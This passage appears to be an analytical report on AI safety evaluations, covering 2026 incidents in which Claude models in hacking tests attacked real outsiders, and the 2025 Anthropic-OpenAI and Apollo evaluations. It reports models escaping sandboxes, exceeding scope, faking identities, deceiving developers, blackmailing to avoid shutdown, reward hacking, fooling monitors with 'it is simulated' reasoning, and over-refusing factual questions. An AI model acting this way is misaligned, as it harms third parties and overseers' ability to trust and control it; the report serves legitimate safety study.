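Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which included training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. According to the assessment Anthropic published on September 9, the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

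The July search failed because Anthropic was wrong about which runs had internet access. The later search depended much less on that judgment, but Claude still had to recognize an incident when it read one. The later search found all four known cases, which is somewhat reassuring. If it had a 50% chance of catching each incident, independently, the chance of catching all four would be about 6%. With an 80% chance for each, it would be 41%. But Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search, and an unknown incident may be harder to recognize.

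Rarity also helps explain why ordinary monitoring missed these incidents. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

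Independent testers also had to examine their own records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had its own incident, scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Anthropic's two explanations

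On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic said the models had false information and believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

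By September 9, Anthropic had come to blame two flaws in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both before. It also admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed, which were based only on what Claude had written, had been too strong.

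Mythos 5's reasoning shows why that was a weak basis. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it, and have the model continue from there many times. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, it should attack less often when the transcript includes evidence that the target is real.

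For Mythos 5, this mostly didn't happen. The researchers added signs that the model was on the real internet just before it committed to publishing the package. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Telling the model outright that the server was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

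The model could read the evidence correctly. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident by itself, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded mainly to evidence about whether it had permission. In the unmodified replays, it engaged with the real company's site 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%), but a banner prohibiting access cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had known that the company was real but had wrongly assumed that it had permission.

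The internal research model's decision to stop looks rather lucky. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where it had stopped, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it had stopped would reach about half after 120 actions. But if the model's decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

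Resampling is limited because the replays begin after the model has started on a course of action, and models tend to continue what they have been doing. Anthropic measured this with a reminder to stay within the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Another limitation is that AI graders scored the replays, and the researchers couldn't check all of the scores by hand.

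### The missing test

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents. One was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. An automated auditor ran it 150 times and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

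The auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often users give Claude an impossible task with unclear limits, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in these tests, it had also said, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. A model that behaves badly in what it correctly takes for a simulation might behave better elsewhere, but the real incidents show that Mythos 5 couldn't reliably tell simulations from reality.

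Comparisons between models are probably safer, though Anthropic cautions against ranking them precisely. In a second group of simulations, the models couldn't finish their work without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in every replication, but its figures show the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of these runs. The tasks involved programming, data work and running servers, so the problem isn't confined to hacking exercises.

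Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. None of its hacking exercises before release had combined "mixed signals of simulation and realism" with a task that couldn't be solved within its scope.

Both behaviors were already known separately. Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without permission. As at OpenAI, the list did not include the combination. A model can seem cautious when a task is possible and the setting is clearly real or clearly fake, yet still fail when the task is impossible and the setting is ambiguous. Unrepresentative test conditions could therefore explain this part of the failure.

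The reasoning that misled the model could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether one of its after-the-fact monitors, designed mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, seeing the reasoning helped, because the monitor flagged the behavior only once the model had described the harm. Anthropic's newer live monitors, built after the incidents to stop models from leaving their sandboxes, caught the behavior reliably.

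### A mistaken belief or a misgeneralized goal

Claude pursued the flag, as its testers had asked, unlike the agent in CoinRun, which pursued the end of the level when its designers wanted the coin. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude had any goal beyond the assigned task, so the simplest explanation is that the models acted on a mistaken belief. Anthropic contributed to that belief by giving them false information. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since correcting its belief about permission stopped the attack, although it should have checked before breaking in.

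It fits Mythos 5 less well. If a false belief had been the whole cause, evidence against it should have changed the model's actions as well as its statements. The model also seems to have held the belief partly because the belief let it carry on. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak, hard-to-interpret hints that it had unspoken doubts.

Goal misgeneralization could explain both the belief and the persistence. The testers presumably wanted the model to get the flag only by means that wouldn't hurt outsiders. Training could rarely teach a model the difference between that goal and getting the flag by any means, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations with no outsiders to hurt. CoinRun's levels were similar in that the coin was always at the far right. Anthropic suggests that such training may also have inclined its models to assume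 they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown which goal Mythos 5 learned.

Or the training may have rewarded the wrong thing (goal misspecification). On August 31, Anthropic described an experiment that tested the effects of such training. It trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated for reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. It attacked in 38% of runs in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, while none of Anthropic's eight production models did.

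So rewarding cheating can produce much worse behavior than Anthropic saw in its own incidents. The experiment doesn't show that cheating caused those incidents, and Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that left the simulated Hugging Face alone. But during a freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for cheating, broken tasks or other faults. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

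Mythos 5's training records are inconclusive. A classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training was not obviously reinforcing it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which had no working solution. In one, the model used a colleague's credit card and reasoned that it was in a sandbox anyway.

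Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one in environments that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained the other without these environments and also penalized it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic's tests showed that the second version was slightly less aligned, by an amount within normal variation, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

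Anthropic now considers leaving out those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with more of the alignment environments. The average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic's decision to omit them resembles OpenAI's with GPT-4o, when managers gave more weight to favorable user data than to testers' doubts, though Anthropic's warning was weaker.

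### An independent tester that made the same assumption

AISI designs its own hacking tests, so its scope was largely independent of Anthropic's. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) specifies that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

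In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The model also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

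AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its scope. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

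AISI writes that it "did not anticipate" that agents would use the internet connection against real people. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also thought that models with alignment training might not need explicit instructions about the internet. Anthropic seems to have made much the same assumption, that a model asked to attack a fictional network would leave everyone else alone. In the formula P(caught) = s × d × a, the two organizations' lists were correlated, so AISI's independence did little to raise s. AISI did better on d, catching the behavior within three days through general security monitoring, while Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

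Once AISI had seen the failure, it could study it directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. With 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

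Mythos 5 often defended its actions with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said doing so would cause harm. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 was the exception. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have done better partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. A good result on the new test could therefore mean a model has learned to recognize the test.

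AISI now tests models for this failure before their release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested before release with its hacking filters off, carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

### New rules for testers and new cases in October

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then asked every organization that runs them with reduced safeguards to accept a set of practices:

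- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model first tries to escape from the sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states what is in and out of scope, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model leaves the scope.

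AISI made similar changes to its own tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

These rules would probably have prevented most of the incidents, but they also give Anthropic more influence over how outsiders test its models. A tester who wants internet access now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. Several of these failures came to light because a model was given a task it couldn't complete, and hacking tests will reveal less about that situation if every task has a solution. Anthropic partly makes up for this by including simulated impossible tasks in its own alignment tests, but there it decides what to simulate.

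Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reported more cases in which Claude took unintended actions on live websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

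Anthropic considered the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The new cases are consistent with the September search, which had ruled out only further incidents at least as severe as the first four. But they weaken another reassurance from September, that such misbehavior was unlikely when nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, because sending a tip to the police involves no hacking.

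The main accounts of these incidents come from the organizations that ran the tests or built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. By early December, METR appeared not to have published the results of either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, examined a company document from August and did not investigate the incidents.

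## Models tested under another organization's threat model

In the 2026 hacking tests, Anthropic and AISI set their scopes separately but made the same mistaken assumption. Two cases from 2025 allow a closer comparison because the model's owner and an outsider tested the same model, or versions of it, for different failures. In one, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. In the other, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it.

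### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The aim was to find blind spots in each company's internal evaluations, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025). All six models were already public, so the results could not have delayed their release.

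Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe models with less protection than the finished products. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it wanted to explore what the models might try to do "rather than conducting full threat modeling". Each company mostly reused tests it already had, so its existing concerns largely determined what it looked for.

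OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual questions and temptations to scheme, including by lying, sandbagging and reward hacking. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work, report wrongdoing on their own initiative or act to keep themselves running. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* describes how Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations and built some fictional scenarios by hand. An automated investigator also examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each.

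Practical constraints also limited which models Anthropic tested. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro because it was incompatible with the interface that Anthropic's testing software best supported.

### Tests that came from each company's own failures

In Anthropic's tests, simulated users asked for help with drug production, weapons and attacks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated far more readily than o3 or the Claude models, and a direct request was often enough. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures.

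Anthropic had recently found a similar fault in its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, describes early versions of Opus 4 that obeyed system prompts to do seriously harmful things, such as shop for illegal goods on the dark web. Anthropic trained most of this behavior out before release. It then tested OpenAI's models with some of the same kinds of request, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Anthropic therefore probably chose what to test in OpenAI's models partly on the basis of its own model's recent failures.

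This is a useful way for a list to spread, but it makes the scores hard to compare, because Anthropic had trained Claude to fix failures of this kind and OpenAI had not had the chance to train its models against Anthropic's tests.

Some of OpenAI's tests were biased the other way. One set checked whether a user could persuade a model to give up its system prompt. It used prompts that OpenAI's red teamers had already found to work against OpenAI's own models. Claude did better than any OpenAI model, as one would expect when the attacks were developed against OpenAI's models. On a simpler test, which hid a password in the model's instructions, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score.

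In one test, models had to act as math tutors and help students without giving them the answer. The two best performers, Sonnet 4 and o3, had different weaknesses. Sonnet 4 resisted claims of outside authority, such as a message from a program director, but more often accepted claims that the tutoring rules had changed during the conversation. o3 showed the reverse pattern. A tester who chose test cases based on one model's known weaknesses could have underestimated the other's.

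### Refusal rates of 0.07% and 70%

Before releasing its models, Anthropic measured how often they refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, such as questions about storing ammunition at home. Opus 4 refused 0.07% of them. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of questions in its hallucination tests. The results are compatible because the companies were worried about different kinds of refusal.

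| Test | What counted as a refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, before release | Declining a harmless request on a sensitive topic | Opus 4: 0.07%; Sonnet 4: 0.23% |
| Anthropic's, in the exchange | Declining inappropriately in an extreme, invented situation | o3: about 4%; Sonnet 4: under 1% |
| OpenAI's, in the exchange | Declining to answer a factual question | Claude models: up to 70% |

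OpenAI asked questions with short, checkable answers and didn't let the models search the web. Sonnet 4 refused 33% of the history questions and 81% of the music questions. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models.

Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. Given 1,000 questions, the first answers all of them, with 500 correct answers and 500 false ones. The second refuses 70% of them and gives 150 of each. A tester who worries about false statements will prefer the second model, and one who worries about unhelpful assistants may well prefer the first.

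OpenAI was already testing its own models for hallucination. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 gave false answers to 51% of the questions in one of these tests, and o4-mini to 79%. The contents page of Anthropic's card lists no test of factual recall. Anthropic did check for "knowing hallucination", in which a model expresses doubts in its reasoning but leaves them out of its answer, and found it in 0.13% of Opus 4's outputs. That check would miss false answers that the model had not doubted in its reasoning.

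This is the clearest difference in scope between the two companies' published tests. Anthropic could have tested factual recall without publishing the results, and it may have wanted Claude to refuse when unsure, so the difference may not reflect an oversight. It was also of modest practical importance, because OpenAI says these questions are almost trivial for current models that can search the web.

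### Confirmations and possible discoveries

OpenAI described most of Anthropic's findings as confirmations. It had seen similar strengths in its reasoning models, and said the weaknesses generally matched its research priorities. It credited Anthropic with exploring some less familiar areas, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and conversations about spirituality and gratitude. But OpenAI said these tests helped confirm that its models behaved well in unusual situations. It didn't name a serious problem it had first learned of from Anthropic.

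Outsiders can't easily check that account. A company looks better if it already knew about a problem, unless it released the model anyway. For GPT-4.1, outsiders can't even compare Anthropic's results with a system card, because OpenAI released the model in April 2025 without one. AllSides (2025) quotes a spokesperson's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

An outside firm had also found GPT-4.1's weakness before Anthropic did. CyberScoop reported in April that SplxAI, an AI red-teaming company, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to allow intentional misuse. Anthropic's finding therefore mainly gave the public more detail. The finding may have been new to OpenAI, or OpenAI may have known and decided that a model below the frontier didn't need a public report.

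OpenAI already knew about sycophancy from its GPT-4o release failure in April, so the result for Anthropic's own model was more surprising. In May, Anthropic had summarized its tests of Opus 4, which included simulated manic or delusional users, as showing "no serious sycophancy". In the exchange with OpenAI that began in June, Anthropic found that Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in longer conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

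Anthropic ran both sets of tests and included sycophancy both times, so the harsher judgment didn't come from an outsider's threat model. OpenAI didn't test Claude for sycophancy. Anthropic had already reported in its system card that Opus 4 sometimes validated problematic claims after a user insisted. Comparing Opus 4 with other companies' models may have made this behavior look worse, or the later tests may have been harder. An exchange can therefore be useful to a model's owner even if the other company's testers never look for the failure.

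### Apollo's warning about an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo in the spring of 2025 to look for blind spots in Anthropic's assessment. This was second-party evaluation in Longpre and Appel's terms, but Apollo largely used methods from its own earlier research. It tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 by giving it goals that conflicted with its developers' wishes and looking for sabotage and deception.

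Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot also took more initiative than earlier models in undermining its developers, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo didn't think it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it internally or externally. Anthropic published this advice in its system card. Fortune (2025) notes that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for releasing system cards late or not at all.

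Anthropic replied that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what it had already seen in the snapshot. If so, Apollo mostly confirmed a known problem, though it also showed that the snapshot compared badly with other companies' models. Anthropic called the increase in such behavior since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

The two organizations understood the failure somewhat differently. Apollo described a model that would deceive its developers when deception served its goal. Anthropic thought the main cause was excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, the fault it later looked for in OpenAI's models. Anthropic pointed out that most of Apollo's tests used prompts instructing the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that none used an ordinary prompt for a helpful assistant.

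While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, so it restored the data and changed its alignment training in several other ways. In one test, early versions of the model almost always agreed to help sell sham medical products through a medical advice app. The final version agreed about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

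But Anthropic had said that obedience explained Apollo's results "largely but not entirely", and it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It judged from its own tests of similar scenarios that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other deployed models. Apollo had reported the problem, but Anthropic itself decided that it was fixed, and no outsider checked the fix before the release.

OpenAI's tests that summer provided a partial check. It ran the scheming tests it had designed with Apollo on the released Opus 4 and other models, putting each model through 13 scenarios 100 times each. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed the least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini schemed about as much. Overall, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

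These results fit Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was roughly in line with other models, but are fairly weak support for it. OpenAI had built almost all the scenarios to expose failures in its own smaller reasoning models. There were only 13 scenarios, so a model that always schemed in one and never in the others would average almost 8%. Some of the models also wrote that they suspected a test, which could have changed how they behaved. Apollo Research has since reported covert behavior, such as lying and sabotage, in Opus 4 and in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so being in line with other models was not a very high standard.

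The blogger nostalgebraist criticized Anthropic over a different problem, which Anthropic had found and left in the released model. When told to act boldly, Opus 4 would sometimes lock users out of systems or email the authorities about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions. The blogger thought Anthropic wasn't worried enough that this tendency would extend to dangerous cases it hadn't thought to test. In its tests for the exchange, Anthropic later found that Opus 4 reported wrongdoing slightly more often than OpenAI's models.

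### Unequal tests and overlapping lists

Differences between an owner's findings and an outsider's may not all be due to their threat models, because the testers, software, access and scoring rules usually differed as well. In Apollo's case, the version of the model also differed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested Claude with StrongREJECT, a standard set of jailbreak attempts, but their versions of the test differed considerably. Anthropic had another model write the attacks, and reported that at least one succeeded on 18.2% of prompts against Opus 4 without extended reasoning and 2.2% with it. OpenAI chose 60 questions, tried about 20 variations of each, and scored the answers differently. In OpenAI's test, Claude at first looked less resistant than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader.

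OpenAI still learned from this test that Claude was most vulnerable when someone rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past. Anthropic's card doesn't break down its results by type of attack, so this finding may have been new to Anthropic.

Anthropic's tests had their own problems. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score conversations, and its software didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practices, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. It also designed some scenarios around Claude's known tendencies. In one set of scenarios, o3 tried to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down in 9% of runs, and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic's system card reports 84% for Opus 4 in a version of such a scenario, but the scenarios weren't the same, so the rates can't be compared directly.

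To isolate the effect of a list, researchers would have to give the same testers both lists and keep the model and conditions the same. Sheshadri and colleagues came closer when they gave one automated investigator another tool's results and watched its searches change. When one company tests another's model, it would also help if the owner recorded its list and findings before the outsider started, so that readers could see which results were new to the owner without relying on its memory.

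The lists of failures to test in these cases weren't independent. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers from both companies have published together on monitoring models' reasoning. Apollo tested models for both companies. The Decoder described earlier tests in which Apollo gave o3 a fixed computing budget or made it promise not to use a forbidden tool. OpenAI then used very similar scenarios on Claude. Apollo had therefore helped write part of the list that OpenAI brought to the exchange.

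Such an overlap makes a second list less likely to add anything new. The differences, such as factual recall at OpenAI and conversations with delusional users at Anthropic, seem to reflect each company's recent experience more than deep disagreement about what could go wrong. A list from a hospital or a consumer group might have differed much more from both companies' lists.

### Wider tests after the exchange

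eWeek reported that Anthropic expected joint tests like this one to remain rare. They depend on rivals getting along well enough to cooperate. In the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

Some later studies covered more companies, but one group still chose the tests. In a 2025 study with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, participants in Anthropic's fellowship program generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. The study also found contradictions and ambiguities in the written specification it examined, so this kind of test can expose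 problems in the rules as well as in a model's behavior.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. Its authors include researchers from Anthropic and AISI, so a model owner and a government tester worked from one list of failures instead of comparing two. When METR assesses company risk reports, by contrast, it examines the owner's argument as well as its tests.

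Outsiders can also use an owner's tools without asking it to take part. Anthropic publicly released Petri, the automated testing tool from Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI built its own test software on top of Petri to simulate a coding agent inside an AI company. AISI wanted a more realistic setting because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Tests built on another organization's tool can inherit some of that organization's assumptions about what to look for, but AISI chose this setting itself.

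## METR's reviews of company risk assessments

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each mostly tested for failures on its own list. An outsider can also examine a developer's list and the argument based on it. Anthropic presents that argument in risk reports, which estimate the catastrophic risk from its models, and METR has reviewed these reports since 2025. In 2026 METR also ran assessments in which it decided more of what to assess. METR's access differed too much between the two arrangements to compare them cleanly, but they show how one outsider works with a company's threat model and with one closer to its own.

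### Anthropic's claim that its threat modeling is sufficient

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, covers the models the company had on July 15. The most capable was an internal model that Anthropic considered slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. The report's three threat models are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

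The misalignment argument consists of eight claims:

- *Claim 1.* The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to carry out harmful plans unnoticed.
- *Claim 2.* The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- *Claim 3.* The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive (present across most situations) and still unknown.
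- *Claim 4.* The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
- *Claim 5.* Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
- *Claim 6.* Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
- *Claim 7.* "Threat modeling is sufficient."
- *Claim 8.* The risk that someone has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

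Claim 3 is stronger than any of the four arguments behind it. Anthropic thinks its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models each make this kind of misalignment "unlikely", while its experience with adversarially designed training and the particular training it gave these models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the odds of misalignment start out even and each argument halves them. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about a 6% chance. If all four share one blind spot, they are worth little more than a single argument, and the chance is still about 33%. They could share such a blind spot if the model recognizes tests and behaves well in them.

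The other claims are mostly about how likely or harmful the listed failures are, while Claim 7 has to rule out that something important is missing from the list. The argument can still hold if the threat model has small gaps, but not if it has large ones. For example, if the listed failures carry a hypothetical 0.1% risk of catastrophe and account for 90% of the total risk, the total is about 0.11%. If they account for only 10%, the total is 1%.

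Anthropic spends about two pages on Claim 7, the completeness claim, and about twelve on Claim 3. Length is a crude measure, but completeness is the hardest of these claims to support because the evidence against it would be a failure that nobody at the company has thought of.

The report's limitations section mostly covers ways Anthropic might misjudge known problems. It warns that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. It comes closest to admitting that its list of problems is incomplete when it warns that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

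A separate section sets out considerations that the misalignment argument does not cover. The whole report also covers only catastrophic risk, so it leaves out matters such as hallucination and job losses. A report of this kind would probably also leave out the flattery that OpenAI shipped in GPT-4o and most leaks from office assistants. This limit is reasonable for a document about catastrophes, and it helps that Anthropic states it, but it means that a "low" rating does not cover everything that could go wrong with Claude.

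### METR's verdict in October

METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and those changes did not affect the conclusions.

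METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

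So METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of the argument. The conclusion depends mostly on Claim 1, which is the one of the eight claims most likely to stop being true as models improve. If a later model can carry out long, harmful plans without being noticed, Anthropic will need the parts of its case that METR found weak.

The arrangement also limited what METR could say about Claim 7. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can notice a gap in the list, but has no transcripts or staff interviews that might reveal a failure the company overlooked.

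### Changes that came from earlier reviews

METR had more material to review in 2025, when Anthropic piloted the process on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine pathways, from poisoning the training data of future models to sabotaging decisions in a major government. METR and an internal Anthropic team both reviewed the report.

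METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed the list, agreeing that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall. This is much the same as Claim 7, and METR raised no issue with the reasoning. It did find a route missing from two of the pathways, which it rated a minor issue. METR said Anthropic had considered how a model might botch safety experiments or code, but had paid too little attention to how it might steer a research team toward the wrong work.

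The review's most useful contribution came from METR's questions about whether training had penalized the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who reads its chain of thought. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had applied no such pressure, and Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

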